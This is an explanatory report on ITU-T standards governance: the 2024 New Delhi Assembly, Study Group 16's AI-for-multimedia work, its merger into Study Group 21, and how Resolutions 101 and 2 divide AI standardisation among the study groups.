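# The 2024 World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly and the AI mandate of ITU-T Study Group 16, now Study Group 21

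## How the Assembly steers standards work, and what Study Group 16 did on AI

The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA) governs ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. According to ITU's *World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA-24)* page, it meets every four years and last met in New Delhi from 15 to 24 October 2024. WTSA-24 set ITU-T's work for 2025–2028. It merged Study Group 16, the ITU-T body for multimedia standards, with Study Group 9, which dealt with cable television and broadband, to form Study Group 21, as ITU explains on Study Group 16's archived web page. The new group inherited the work on artificial intelligence. The mandate for 2025–2028 therefore belongs to Study Group 21, and the name "Study Group 16" applies only to work done up to the end of 2024.

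### Members

Governments belong to ITU as Member States, but companies and universities also take part in ITU-T and do much of the drafting. ITU (2024), a report to the New Delhi Assembly, counted 268 Sector Members (mostly companies and other organisations with full access to the work), 234 Associates (which pay less and take part in a single study group) and 172 academic members. Seventy-six of the Associates were small and medium-sized firms paying a reduced fee. Between January 2022 and September 2024, ITU-T approved more than 900 new and revised standards and related texts on subjects from submarine cables to digital payments, and a small part of this work concerned AI.

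### From a resolution to a standard

The Assembly directs standards work through resolutions but does not write technical standards itself. Under its rules of procedure, ITU's *Resolution 1* (2022), it approves the programme of work, decides which study groups to keep, close or create, allots work to each and appoints their chairs. Member States and Sector Members may both propose resolutions, but if there is a vote, only Member States take part. Resolution 2 sets each study group's scope.

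A study group divides its work into Questions, each of which describes an area to study and normally leads to one or more standards. ITU-T numbers Questions by group, so Question 5/16 is Question 5 of Study Group 16. Members submit written contributions, which may propose a new document or new text for an existing one. Experts discuss the contributions and edit the draft under a chair called a rapporteur. Each document under development is called a work item. A finished standard is called a Recommendation, which Resolution 1 defines as an answer to a Question or to part of one. Recommendations are voluntary unless a national law or a contract makes them binding.

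A mandate mostly gives a study group permission to work on a topic. Progress depends on members submitting text, and a work item can sit idle if they don't. ITU's secretariat, the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau, must report any item that has received no contributions over the interval of two study group meetings.

Recommendation F.748.24, which took three years, gives an idea of the pace. In April 2021, the AI experts of Study Group 16 agreed to start nine work items, including one on federated machine learning, in which several organisations train a model together while each keeps its own data (ITU, 2021). The item was to provide a framework for evaluating what each participant contributes. ITU (2024) lists its approval at a meeting in Rennes, France, in April 2024.

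When a subject concerns several study groups, the Assembly or its advisory group can name one of them the lead study group. The lead group studies the core Questions, maintains the overall framework and coordinates the other groups' work, but it has to respect their mandates.

### Consent and determination

Drafts reach approval by one of two routes. Most take the Alternative Approval Process (AAP), which ITU introduced in 2001. When the experts think a draft is ready, the study group, or a working party that handles several of its Questions, gives its consent. The word is misleading, because consent does not approve anything. It means only that the text is mature enough for the final review to begin. The steps after that, as ITU, in *Standards approval*, sets them out, are these:

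1. The secretariat posts the draft, and Member States and Sector Members have four weeks to comment. This is the last call.
2. If they send nothing beyond editorial corrections, the Recommendation is approved.
3. If they send more, experts revise the text and the secretariat posts it again for an additional review of three weeks.
4. If comments still come in, the draft goes to the next study group meeting. The chair may also send it there straight after the last call when time is short.

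Companies and governments have the same opportunity to comment. ITU says this approval process takes two months on average and five weeks at the shortest. Drafting, which comes first, can take years.

The Traditional Approval Process (TAP) is for texts with regulatory implications. A text first goes through a step called determination, then waits for approval at a later meeting, where governments can delay it. A study group can also move a draft from the faster Alternative Approval Process (AAP) to TAP, as the status codes in ITU's *About AAP* show. At Rennes the group approved one AI text under TAP, F.748.23 on deep learning for "crowdsensing" (gathering data from many people's devices), only after discussing Member States' concerns. Member States also objected to two other drafts, which set requirements for remote driving and for drones that use machine vision. The group turned both into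 technical reports, which are not standards.

Study Group 16 approved its first TAP Recommendation, on distributed ledgers, only in the 2017–2021 study period. For 2022–2024, ITU (2025) lists 20 of the group's work items under TAP. Governments had evidently begun to see some multimedia standards, including some on AI, as matters of regulation.

### What can change between Assemblies

A study group's four-year mandate can change between Assemblies. The Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group (TSAG) meets at least once a year, and ITU's *Resolution 22* (2024), which the Assembly revised in New Delhi, lets it restructure study groups, establish new ones and appoint chairs to serve until the next Assembly. TSAG can also approve new and revised Questions, name a lead study group where work overlaps, and create or close temporary groups. The stated grounds for restructuring are members'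 needs and changes in the market, and such grounds would be easy to find for AI. TSAG must report its use of these powers to the next Assembly.

Because of the pandemic, the Assembly due in 2020 did not meet until March 2022, in Geneva, though it kept the name WTSA-20. In the meantime, TSAG endorsed a revised set of Questions for every study group, which took effect on 18 January 2021. Among other changes for Study Group 16, speech and audio coding joined video coding in a single Question. The delay also extended the study period that began in 2017 until the 2022 Assembly and shortened the next one, which lasted only from 2022 to 2024.

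In New Delhi the Assembly left Resolution 1 unchanged. In a WTSA Action, an instruction that carries less weight than a resolution, it told TSAG to submit agreed changes to the next Assembly in 2028 (ITU, 2024). In another, it told TSAG to study how well the system of lead study groups works and to clarify the criteria for choosing them (ITU, 2024). ITU's work programme lists the revision of Resolution 1 as low priority.

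### Question 5/16

Study Group 16 held seven lead roles in its last study period: multimedia technologies, internet television and digital signage, human factors and accessibility, multimedia in vehicles, digital health, digital culture, and distributed ledgers. It had no lead role on AI, but it did have a Question on AI and multimedia, which it had created itself.

The 2016 Assembly had assigned the group twelve Questions, none on AI. Experts working under two of these, on multimedia applications and on human factors, were already writing texts about speech translation, language learning and question-answering systems. Midway through the study period, the group added Question 5/16, "Artificial intelligence-enabled multimedia applications". The group's report to the 2022 Assembly lists the first meeting of experts on this Question in Nanjing, China, in July 2019 (ITU, 2022). So the members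 brought up the subject first, and the Assembly adopted it later.

The argument for the Question was about data. If every company labels its images, video and sound in its own way, then in the example given in ITU's *Artificial intelligence-enabled multimedia applications*, what company A has collected is useless to company B. The experts' tasks, as ITU worded them when it renewed the Question, were to:

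- define the scope of AI in multimedia and collect use cases;
- identify requirements for preparing data, including its collection, labelling, control and delivery;
- identify requirements for evaluating how well AI systems perform;
- collect cases in which AI makes multimedia accessible to people with disabilities.

The list was open-ended, but its tasks focus on making products work together and measuring them. None of the tasks concerns misuse or other harm from AI, even though the Question's study items include video surveillance, content screening and the assessment of face recognition.

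The first Recommendation from Question 5/16 was F.748.11, which sets metrics and evaluation methods for benchmarking processors that run deep neural networks. Two more followed in April 2021. F.748.12 is a framework for evaluating deep learning software, and F.748.13 is a technical framework for shared machine learning, in which several parties train a model jointly.

These standards differ in kind from the ones Study Group 16 is known for, such as the H.264 and H.265 video formats, which it developed with the standards bodies ISO and IEC. A video player has to follow H.264 to play H.264 files, but a company can ignore a framework for evaluating deep learning software and its software will still work. Such a framework matters if buyers ask for it in contracts or regulators cite it, but otherwise it may matter very little.

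### How much AI work there was

Over 2017–2021 the whole study group examined 919 contributions and produced 234 new and revised Recommendations. AI was not yet its main business. ITU's summary of results lists fourteen Recommendations under AI, about 6 per cent of the total, and one supplement on AI and blockchain. This count somewhat understates the group's work on AI, because texts on drones and vehicles that use AI appear under other headings.

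By 2024 it was among the busiest parts. At Rennes in April the group took on twelve new AI work items, approved the two TAP texts already mentioned and began the approval of six more:

| Draft | Subject | Route |
|---|---|---|
| F.748.34 | Building multimedia knowledge graph databases with AI | AAP |
| F.748.35 | Trustworthy services based on federated machine learning | AAP |
| F.748.36 | Systems that schedule several algorithms | AAP |
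| F.748.37 | Joint semantic queries of unstructured data across clusters | AAP |
| F.748.38 | General architecture of an AI cloud platform | AAP |
| F.748.39 | AI cloud platform for operating and maintaining smart grids | TAP |

The last gathering before the Assembly was a one-day joint meeting of the group's working parties in Geneva on 30 August. In the preparatory sessions, held online and in person, 59 participants in Question 5/16 discussed 40 contributions and updated 27 work items, according to ITU's *Joint WP1/16, 2/16 and 3/16 results (30 August 2024)* (2024). By comparison, the sessions on surveillance and other visual systems had 32 participants and 21 contributions. The joint meeting gave consent to five drafts, four from Question 5/16 and the other a standard on safe listening in video games.

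The three people who ran the Question 5/16 meeting came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and China Telecom. Foreign firms could join, and Meta became a Sector Member active in Study Group 16 in 2024. But because the system depends on contributions, those who send people and submit text have a large say in what the standards cover.

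Other Questions also worked on AI. In April 2024 the digital health experts completed Recommendations on quality control of medical images for machine learning (F.781.1) and on assessing the quality of AI software that counts as a medical device (F.781.2). The image-coding experts were working with ISO and IEC on JPEG AI, which uses machine learning to compress still images. The group also opened a work item, H.MMAuth, on a framework for verifying whether multimedia content is authentic, which ITU thought could help against fake news.

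During the 2017–2021 period, Study Group 16 dropped a draft Recommendation on face recognition in visual surveillance after long discussions involving a number of Member States. ITU calls this area of work "controversial".

### The focus group on AI for health

ITU-T uses focus groups to explore a subject before it is ready for standards. These groups may include people from outside the membership, but they cannot adopt Recommendations. Study Group 16 set up its Focus Group on AI for Health in July 2018 in partnership with the World Health Organization (WHO). The group, led by Thomas Wiegand of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Germany, aimed to develop a standard way to assess AI methods used in diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions. Anyone could take part for free.

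The focus group worked from September 2018 to September 2023 and held 18 meetings. Part of it wrote general guidance on ethics, regulation, data quality and clinical evaluation. The rest divided into 24 topic groups, which tested the guidance on specific problems such as tuberculosis, falls among the elderly and identifying snakes from their bites. The focus group also built an open-source software platform as a proof of concept for running such assessments. It had more than 50 documents in preparation in early 2022 and finished with 36.

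This was the part of Study Group 16's AI work that dealt most directly with whether AI systems are safe to use, and it involved regulators from the United States, the European Union, China, India and Germany. Its documents were not standards. When the study group reviewed the final report in April 2024, it left it to Questions 5/16 and 28/16 (digital health) to consider which of the 36 documents could become ITU-T texts. ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization agreed to continue the collaboration outside the study group, as a Global Initiative on AI for Health. Study Group 16 had also run a focus group on AI in self-driving vehicles, which closed in September 2022, and by the time of the New Delhi Assembly it had no focus groups left.

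## The merger of Study Group 16 into Study Group 21: structure, Questions and leaders

The plan to merge Study Groups 9 and 16 was almost nine months old when the Assembly opened in New Delhi, and the two groups had drafted most of it themselves. The merger was ITU-T's first consolidation of study groups in 16 years, according to *Results of 2024 International Telecommunication Union (ITU) World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA-24)* (2024), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. During that period, TSAG, the advisory group, had added Study Group 20 on the Internet of Things in 2015.

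### From Japan's proposal to "Study Group C"

Japan proposed the merger at TSAG's meeting in Geneva from 22 to 26 January 2024. In opening remarks, one speaker linked it to Resolution 99, the Assembly's text on restructuring the study groups, and hoped for a "more productive and efficient structure" (ITU, 2024). A working party then asked the full meeting to agree to the integration (ITU, 2024). TSAG found "wide support" and wrote to both groups. The letter suggested that their chairs or management teams work out the best way forward, particularly which working parties and Questions the new group should have (ITU, 2024). TSAG approved the letter on 26 January and set 30 June as the deadline (ITU, 2024).

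TSAG could have merged the two study groups itself, but it left the decision to the assembly in New Delhi, giving the groups time to design their successor.

The leaders of Study Groups 9 and 16 formed a joint management team to draft the terms of reference for the merged group. It had no number yet, so they called it "Study Group C". The team combined the two groups' Questions on coordination, and did the same with their Questions on accessibility. A combined text of Questions 10/9 and 1/16 was ready by mid-May, according to the entry for ITU's *Output* (2024). Meanwhile, Study Group 16 updated its own mandate and Questions, mainly to add work on the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). ITU notes that the group did not agree to a proposal for a separate metaverse Question. The merged group later had to take the matter up again.

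The two chairs submitted ITU's *Report of the JMT9&16 on the consolidation of SG9 and SG16* (2024) to TSAG in July. TSAG reviewed the draft mandate at its meeting from 29 July to 2 August. The ITU secretariat then put the draft before the Assembly in a compilation of proposed changes to *Resolution 2* (ITU, 2024).

### Reasons for the merger, and a rival text

ITU presented the plan at a workshop in September 2024. In the programme, it wrote that the merger would bring together experts from the multimedia and cable television industries, reduce overlap and foster innovation. The two groups' work did overlap. Study Group 9 was the lead group for delivering audiovisual content over cable, and Study Group 16 for internet television. Cable operators are moving their services from dedicated radio-frequency channels to the internet protocol, a shift discussed at the workshop as "IP migration".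 Once a cable company sends television as internet packets, it makes less sense for separate groups to write the standards for cable and internet television.

European governments supported the plan. Their regional body, the European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations (CEPT), included Study Group C in its *Proposed modification to Resolution 2* (2024). CEPT argued that, across ITU-T, work on similar topics should move to the group that leads on the topic, which would make standardisation more harmonised and efficient.

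The Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC), whose members include Russia and other former Soviet states, sent a rival text a week later. RCC's *Proposed modifications of Resolution 2* (2024) contains no Study Group C and keeps Study Groups 9 and 16 separate. RCC's members had reviewed what the study groups sent to TSAG and adopted what they considered "most acceptable". The introduction contains no argument against the merger, so it is hard to tell how strongly they objected.

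The Assembly approved the merger, which reduced the number of study groups from eleven to ten. The adopted version of ITU's *Resolution 2* (2024) records the merger in a footnote. A small part of RCC's wording may have survived. RCC had wanted digital multimedia services in fields such as health and culture "to support those domains". The draft scope for Study Group C had services "in various verticals", which became "to support various verticals" in the adopted scope of Study Group 21.

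The new group also took over its predecessors' standards, including the H series, which includes the video formats, and most of the J series, which covers cable. It held its first meeting in Geneva from 13 to 24 January 2025, with 499 participants from 39 countries. ITU (2025), the group's first report to TSAG, treats this meeting as the end of the merger process.

### Lead roles before and after

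Study Group 16 had seven lead roles, and Study Group 21 has nine, including two that came from Study Group 9.

| Lead role of Study Group 21 | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Multimedia technologies, applications, systems and services | Study Group 16 |
| Integrated broadband cable networks | Study Group 9 |
| Audiovisual content processing and delivery, including cable, internet television and digital signage | One role from each group, combined and widened |
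| Human factors and accessibility | Study Group 16 |
| Multimedia in vehicles | Study Group 16 |
| Multimedia in digital health | Study Group 16 |
| Digital culture | Study Group 16 |
| Multimedia aspects of distributed ledgers | Study Group 16 |
| Immersive multimedia, including the metaverse | New |

Only the last of the nine lead roles is new to ITU-T. None of the nine is for AI itself. The only ITU-T lead role that mentions AI covers its use in future networks and belongs to Study Group 13.

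The Assembly narrowed the new role before adopting it. The draft had covered immersive multimedia "including metaverse and other emerging technologies", and the Assembly deleted everything after "metaverse". With the longer wording, Study Group 21 could have claimed to lead on almost any new technology, including AI. Study Group 20 had also wanted the metaverse in one of its lead roles, on smart cities, but received the "citiverse" (the metaverse for cities) instead.

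Even on the metaverse, Study Group 21 has less control than its title suggests. The DNS Research Federation (DNSRF) reports in *WTSA-24*, its account of the Assembly, that delegates agreed to centralise metaverse work in TSAG and to require formal coordination across study groups. In DNSRF's view, this limits the influence of any one group and its chair.

Other changes to the draft also protected neighbouring groups. The draft gave Study Group C work on quality of service and end-to-end performance, subjects close to those of Study Group 12. The adopted text refers more loosely to the quality of multimedia applications and delivery systems. Study Group 21 is also to coordinate with Study Group 17 on security. The adopted text omits the draft's request that the group consider the "societal and ethical aspects of intelligent applications".

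### Two sets of Questions, end to end

The joint team put the two groups' Questions one after the other rather than redesigning them from scratch. ITU calls this a "concatenation approach". The aim was to bring the two communities together at first while preserving their work. Questions 1 to 13 cover the subjects of Study Group 16, Questions 14 to 22 cover cable, and Question 0 handles coordination and planning.

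At its first meeting the group divided the 22 Questions among four working parties:

| Working party | Questions | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Integrated broadband and cable television systems | 14–22 | Cable networks and terminals, television transmission, content protection, AI functions in cable networks |
| 2. Multimedia digital services and human aspects | 1–4 | Accessibility, digital health, digital culture, user interfaces |
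| 3. Media authenticity, processing and AI-enabled applications | 5–7 | AI applications, coding of video and sound, intelligent visual systems |
| 4. Infrastructure for multimedia systems, services and applications, including metaverse | 8–13 | Immersive live events, metaverse, vehicles, conferencing, distributed ledgers, streaming |

The group accepted its managers' proposal for this structure with one change, the word "authenticity" in the title of Working Party 3.

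The AI Question kept its subject and number, moving from Question 5/16 to Question 5/21. Yuntao Wang of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, its rapporteur in September 2024, was still a contact for it in 2026. Internet television and content delivery also kept their number, moving from Question 13/16 to Question 13/21. Digital health moved from Question 28/16 to Question 2/21, and Masahito Kawamori, rapporteur for the old Question, is the contact for the new one. Accessibility, which had belonged to both groups, became Question 1/21. Its contact is Avinash Agarwal, an Indian official who presented Study Group 9's accessibility work at the September workshop.

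The merger also brought in a second Question with AI in its title, Question 20/21, which deals with AI-enabled functions in cable networks. AI had been more visible in the mandate of Study Group 9, the cable group, than in that of Study Group 16, whose general description did not mention it. The line on AI in Study Group 21's description closely follows the one in Study Group 9's.

Joining the Questions in this way let experts carry on with their drafts without first negotiating over who owned what, and at the January meeting the group consented to 43 draft texts and opened 67 new work items. But it also postponed the actual merging. Most of the former Study Group 9 sat in Working Party 1 with its own Questions, and shared a chair and a plenary with the rest of the group. If the purpose was to reduce overlap, most of that work was still to be done in January 2025.

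### Merging the cable Questions

In January 2025, Study Group 21 set up an ad hoc group, led by the study group's chair, on the future structure of its Questions. The ad hoc group was to coordinate proposals for rewriting or rearranging the Questions, aiming for a better structure within about two years, and to help the study group prepare for the next Assembly in 2028. In the meantime, the study group asked TSAG to approve revised texts of Question 6/21, on coding, and Question 9/21, which includes the metaverse.

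The first mergers came in July 2026. The ad hoc group met on 10 July, and the closing plenary confirmed three agreements, which ITU (2026) lists in its summary of the meeting:

- Question 15, on software for distributing content over cable networks, merged with Question 16, on terminal devices such as set-top boxes.
- Question 17, on the transmission of packet data over cable, merged with Question 21, on the transmission of television and sound signals.
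- Question 18, on internet-based applications for cable television, merged with Question 19, on platforms for advanced services.

The three mergers reduced the nine cable Questions to six and the total from 22 to 19, not counting Question 0. Each merger joined two cable Questions, so the cable community's Questions remained separate from those of the old Study Group 16, as they had been when the two lists were concatenated.

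Cable probably came first because it had relatively little work. Working Party 1 had nine of the 22 Questions, but in July 2026 it accounted for only 8 of the 63 new work items and 5 of the 46 drafts that received consent. Working Party 3, which has three Questions, including the main one on AI, took on 22 new items. Working Party 1 had also produced the fewest temporary documents at the first meeting in January 2025, with 45 of the 280 filed under the four working parties.

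The group also did not add a Question on the metaverse. In January 2025 it extended an ad hoc group inherited from Study Group 16 and asked it to consider the advantages and disadvantages of a separate Question, along with the workload of Question 9/21. In the July 2026 list of Questions, the metaverse is still part of Question 9/21. The ad hoc group on the structure of Questions will continue until the 2028 Assembly, and the Questions on AI could still change.

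### The chair and vice-chairs

Noah Luo of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, chairs Study Group 21. He had chaired Study Group 16 before the merger, so the larger of the two communities kept its leader. In July 2026 the group confirmed its management, with eleven vice-chairs:

| Country | Vice-chair | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Roberto Mitsuake Hirayama | ANATEL, the telecommunications regulator |
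| India | Avinash Agarwal | Ministry of Communications |
| Japan | Kei Kawamura | KDDI |
| Kenya | Joseph Onaya | Communications Authority |
| South Korea | Shin-Gak Kang | ETRI, a research institute |
| Sweden | Lukasz Litwic | Ericsson |
| Tunisia | Sarra Rebhi | National Tunisian Broadcasting Office |
| Turkey | Mehmet Özdem | Turk Telekom |
| United Kingdom | Vincent Affleck | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
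| United States | Justin Ridge | Nokia |
| Uzbekistan | Sirojiddin Usmanov | Ministry of Digital Technologies |

The vice-chairs come from five continents, but five of the six working party chairs and co-chairs work for East Asian organisations. Three work for Japanese organisations, one for a Korean institute and one for a Chinese company. The sixth is Ridge, who leads Working Party 3 with Yuan Zhang of China Telecom, so the two of them oversee the main AI Question. Kang, who co-chairs Working Party 4, and Hideki Yamamoto of the Japanese company OKI, who chairs Working Party 2, were both vice-chairs of Study Group 16. Kawamura, a new vice-chair in 2024, runs the working party on cable.

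### The vote on study group posts

ITU usually fills such posts by consensus, but in New Delhi it had to hold a vote because Russia blocked nominations from North America and Europe. DNSRF describes Russia's move as a response to those regions' support for Ukraine and their opposition to Russian candidates. Only Member States vote, so the companies and institutes that employ many of the candidates had no say at this stage.

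DNSRF reports that European and North American candidates won every post they sought, with an average of 82 of 92 votes (89 per cent). Russian candidates won none, though they averaged 42 of 94 votes (about 45 per cent). DNSRF notes that this defied predictions of how a vote in a UN body might go, and expects Russia and its allies to prepare better for the next one.

DNSRF gives only averages and does not name the posts at stake, so it is unclear whether those in Study Group 21 were among them. It seems likely that some were, since the group has vice-chairs from the United Kingdom, Sweden and the United States, all in the regions whose nominations Russia blocked, and none from Russia.

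On 19 October, five days before the Assembly closed, the news agency IANS reported in *WTSA-2024* (2024) that Indian candidates had won posts in all ten study groups. India kept the chair of one group and gained vice-chairs in the other nine. With a further post on the vocabulary committee, its leadership positions rose from seven to eleven.

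## What the Assembly decided about AI: Resolution 101 and the division of AI work

Delegates in New Delhi voted on the study group posts but negotiated the Assembly's text on AI. The result was ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), a new three-page text on standards for AI "in support of" telecommunications and information and communication technologies (ICTs). It is narrower than some governments wanted. It matters less for Study Group 21 than Resolution 2, on each group's scope, which the Assembly revised at the same meeting.

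### Three proposals

The Internet Society's *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024), a table of outcomes from a non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet, lists three proposals that led to the resolution. One came from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT/37A43/1), one from the RCC (RCC/40A9/1), and one from Australia, Canada and the United States (AUS/CAN/USA/51/1), although Australia also belongs to the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity. The table lists no common proposal on AI from Africa, the Arab states, Europe or the Americas, although all six regions sent proposals on the metaverse.

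The Internet Society notes that several proposals suggested a broad scope for AI standards, whereas the adopted text covers only AI that supports telecommunications and ICTs. DNSRF reports that negotiators also left out a request to instruct ITU-T to work on AI safety and trustworthiness, and another to create a working group on AI under the ITU Council, the group of elected governments that oversees ITU between its main conferences.

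Neither account links these requests to a particular proposal. If more than one of the three texts was broad, at least one of the two regional texts must have been. The text from Australia, Canada and the United States is the most likely to have been narrow, because the United States argued in 2026 against a larger ITU role in regulating AI, though that was two years after the Assembly and under a different administration.

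The Assembly invited members to take part in an existing Council group, which deals with the UN's development goals, and to monitor ITU's work on AI. This invitation may have been influenced by the request for a Council working group. AI also got a full resolution, while proposals on digital identity and post-quantum cryptography became WTSA Actions, which in DNSRF's view "lack teeth". DNSRF credits young delegates from South Africa and Brazil with getting the AI text adopted.

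### What the instructions cover

Only two of the nine operative paragraphs in Resolution 101 give instructions to study groups. The groups are to continue applying AI to telecommunications and ICTs when they write Recommendations, guidelines and assessment procedures, in areas such as running networks, saving energy, reliability, security and the Internet of Things. They are also to review their AI-related Recommendations periodically and update them as the technology changes. Neither instruction has a deadline, and the instruction to "continue" applying AI does not require any group to start new work.

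The other seven paragraphs concern the secretariat and the members. The Director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau must share information about ITU-T's work on AI. The Director must also work with the Secretary-General and the heads of ITU's radio and development bureaux to support AI for Good (ITU's platform for finding practical uses of AI), look for ways to cooperate on standards, and give technical guidance, particularly to developing countries. The Assembly invited members to monitor ITU's work, promote ITU-T's Recommendations and share their experience.

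The phrase "in support of telecommunications/ICTs" limits the resolution to AI that serves a network, a device or a service. The resolution does not define "ICT", so how much this excludes depends on how the term is read. A strict reading would include software that saves energy in a mobile network but exclude a general standard for testing chatbots. A loose reading would include that standard too, because a chatbot would itself count as an ICT.

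The phrase "within their mandates" refers to Resolution 2, where ITU defines a study group's mandate as its general area of responsibility and its set of Questions. Resolution 101 therefore does not change what a group may study, and a group with AI in its mandate can continue that work whether or not the result helps telecommunications. TSAG can approve new Questions between Assemblies, so a mandate can grow without any change to Resolution 101, as long as the Questions fit the group's general area.

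Study Group 21, for example, could take on a draft standard for labelling AI-generated video because it is responsible for multimedia, although such a standard is not among the examples in Resolution 101. A standard for detecting bias in recruitment software would not clearly fall within any study group's remit, and the resolution would not assign it to one.

### Safety and trustworthiness

The wording of Resolution 101 supports DNSRF's report that negotiators kept out an instruction on safety and trustworthiness. The word "safety" does not appear in the resolution, and "safe" appears only in the title of a UN General Assembly resolution that the preamble recalls. "Trustworthiness" appears twice, both times in the preamble. In one of these passages, the Assembly noted a need for technical standards to improve the "efficiency, capabilities and trustworthiness" of AI-enabled telecommunications.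 The matching instruction to study groups mentions tools to enhance efficiency and capabilities, but not trustworthiness.

Preambles to ITU resolutions contain no instructions, as the Internet Society explains, but members can still cite them in other meetings to justify starting work. They can also treat the wording as agreed. A company that wants a study group to take up trustworthy AI in networks can therefore cite the preamble to Resolution 101, although it cannot claim that the Assembly ordered the work. It could also propose much the same work under the heading of "reliability" or "security", which are both in the instructions.

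DNSRF's report applies only to Resolution 101. In Resolution 2, ITU asks Study Group 21 to take "responsible/trustworthy/explainable AI principles" into account and includes secure AI systems in the scope of Study Group 17. So the Assembly refused a general instruction on trustworthy AI but accepted narrower ones for particular study groups.

### How Resolution 2 divides AI

Six of the ten study groups have AI in their parts of Resolution 2:

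| Study group | Work on AI |
|---|---|
| 12. Quality of service | Quality parameters and assessment methods related to AI; speech quality where AI handles coding or noise reduction |
| 13. Future networks | AI and machine learning in future networks, including 6G |
| 15. Transport, access and home networks | AI that automates networks and helps them manage themselves |
| 17. Security | AI as a security tool; the security of AI systems that support telecommunications; threats that AI makes worse |
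| 20. Internet of Things and smart cities | Assessment of AI for cities; AI-enabled applications of connected devices |
| 21. Multimedia and cable | AI-enabled multimedia systems and applications, including AI-assisted delivery of audiovisual content |

No group is in charge of AI as a whole. Study Group 13 comes closest, as lead study group on "artificial intelligence, including machine learning for future networks". This role is more naturally read as covering only AI for future networks, because the group's points of guidance deal with that subject and ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), the Secretary-General's report to the Council, describes its responsibilities in the same way. However, because of the comma, a member could read it as a lead role on all AI.

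Study Group 17's share of the AI work is the closest to AI safety in the everyday sense. The group is to study how to protect AI systems from attack and how to counter threats that advances in AI create, including the "unintended consequences of generative AI". Its subject is security, so harm that involves no security threat would be hard to include in its work.

Resolution 101 does not set up a body to coordinate AI work across the study groups, order a gap analysis, or give TSAG any task. For the metaverse, by contrast, the Assembly set up a joint coordination activity under TSAG. For digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments), it ordered a gap analysis and told TSAG to coordinate the standards work in light of the results. The Assembly also added AI work in the revised Resolution 92, on mobile networks, where it told Study Group 13 to study the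 application of AI as well as machine learning, according to the Internet Society.

In practice, the division of AI work is looser than in the table. Resolution 2 does not mention AI under Study Groups 2, 5 or 11, but all three work on it, as ITU told the Council in March 2026. Study Group 2, which deals with the operation of networks, has a toolkit for managing them with AI. Study Group 11, on signalling and testing, has a new standard on monitoring machine learning. Study Group 5, on the environment, has a new standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems. This work doesn't break the rules, because most mandates describe a subject rather than a technology. But almost any group can find some AI in its field, so "within their mandates" is a weak limit. The Study Group 5 standard is also not obviously about AI "in support of" telecommunications.

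Newer subjects can also lack a lead group. Resolution 2 does not mention AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and no group has a lead role on them. By March 2026, Study Group 13 was working on how agents collaborate and communicate, and Study Group 17 was working on security threats, trust frameworks and identity management for agents. An agent's identity is relevant to both groups' work.

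### Multimedia in 2022 and 2024

The new wording mainly gave existing AI work on multimedia a firmer basis. In 2022 only the cable group's general description mentioned AI, so Study Group 16 had to base its AI work on its broad responsibility for multimedia. For the 2024 general description of Study Group 21, ITU adapted the cable group's line to cover the use of AI to enhance multimedia applications and services as well as broadband. The general description is part of the mandate, so the mandate now explicitly covers AI in multimedia.

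The principles of responsible, trustworthy and explainable AI have less weight. They appear in an annex of "points of guidance", which is not part of the mandate as Resolution 2 defines it. Delegates did not define the principles or refer to a list of them, and a group can take a principle into account and still decide not to apply it. However, Study Group 21 is the only group whose guidance mentions these principles, and members who want a draft to cover explainability can quote that guidance.

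The principles are also more technical than the draft's request on "societal and ethical aspects", which the Assembly dropped. Engineers can at least try to test whether a system's output is explainable, but studying the system's effects on society would have taken the group much further into policy, where governments disagree more.

### Action COM4/2 on "trust"

The word "trust" was sensitive even outside AI. Resolution 2 assigns Study Group 20 work on the privacy and trustworthiness of connected devices and smart cities, and ITU adds in a footnote that Member States may understand aspects of these terms differently. Study Group 13 studies trusted networks and cloud services, and Study Group 17 deals with trust as part of security.

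To bring this work together, the Assembly approved WTSA Action COM4/2 alongside its revised resolution on cybersecurity. It told study groups, including 13, 17 and 20, to set up a coordination mechanism, discuss "trust" and "trustworthiness", and report to TSAG. The Action does not name Study Group 21 or mention AI, but the phrase "inter alia" before the list of groups allows others to join.

COM4/2 requires only deliberation, which is mild even for a WTSA Action. In a companion Action on the security of the Internet of Things, COM4/1, the Assembly told Study Groups 17 and 20 to determine a "demarcation line" between their work. The Internet Society nevertheless advised internet organisations to watch the COM4/2 discussions closely, which seems sensible. If the groups agree on what makes a network or a device trustworthy, AI standards will probably use the same definition. Some of the work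 on trust in AI has since gone to the security experts in Study Group 17, where ITU lists the trust frameworks for AI agents.

### Should the scope be wider?

The usual argument for a narrow scope is that other organisations already write AI standards. DNSRF describes the proposals on AI and the metaverse as part of a contest over which body leads on new technologies. It worries that the Assembly left ITU well placed to standardise emerging technologies and so duplicate work being done elsewhere. The Assembly acknowledged in the preamble to Resolution 101 that many other bodies are developing AI standards.

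Kim Eun-ju (2026), who held senior posts at ITU from 2000 to 2025, makes a similar case in *전쟁과 AI 시대의 국제전기통신연합* ("The International Telecommunication Union in the age of war and AI"). Kim argues that ITU has to choose between a broad role in AI policy and governance and a narrower one that combines AI standards for telecommunications with training for developing countries. Kim also argues that overlap with other bodies would scatter money and responsibility, and that ITU's strengths are radio spectrum, interoperability and help for developing countries.

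Kim also doubts that ITU manages its existing work well enough. By January 2026 it had carried out 40.3 per cent of the recommendations it had accepted from the UN's inspection unit, the lowest rate among 28 organisations, whose average was 81.2 per cent. This is a fair reason to hesitate before giving ITU more work, though it has no bearing on the quality of ITU's standards.

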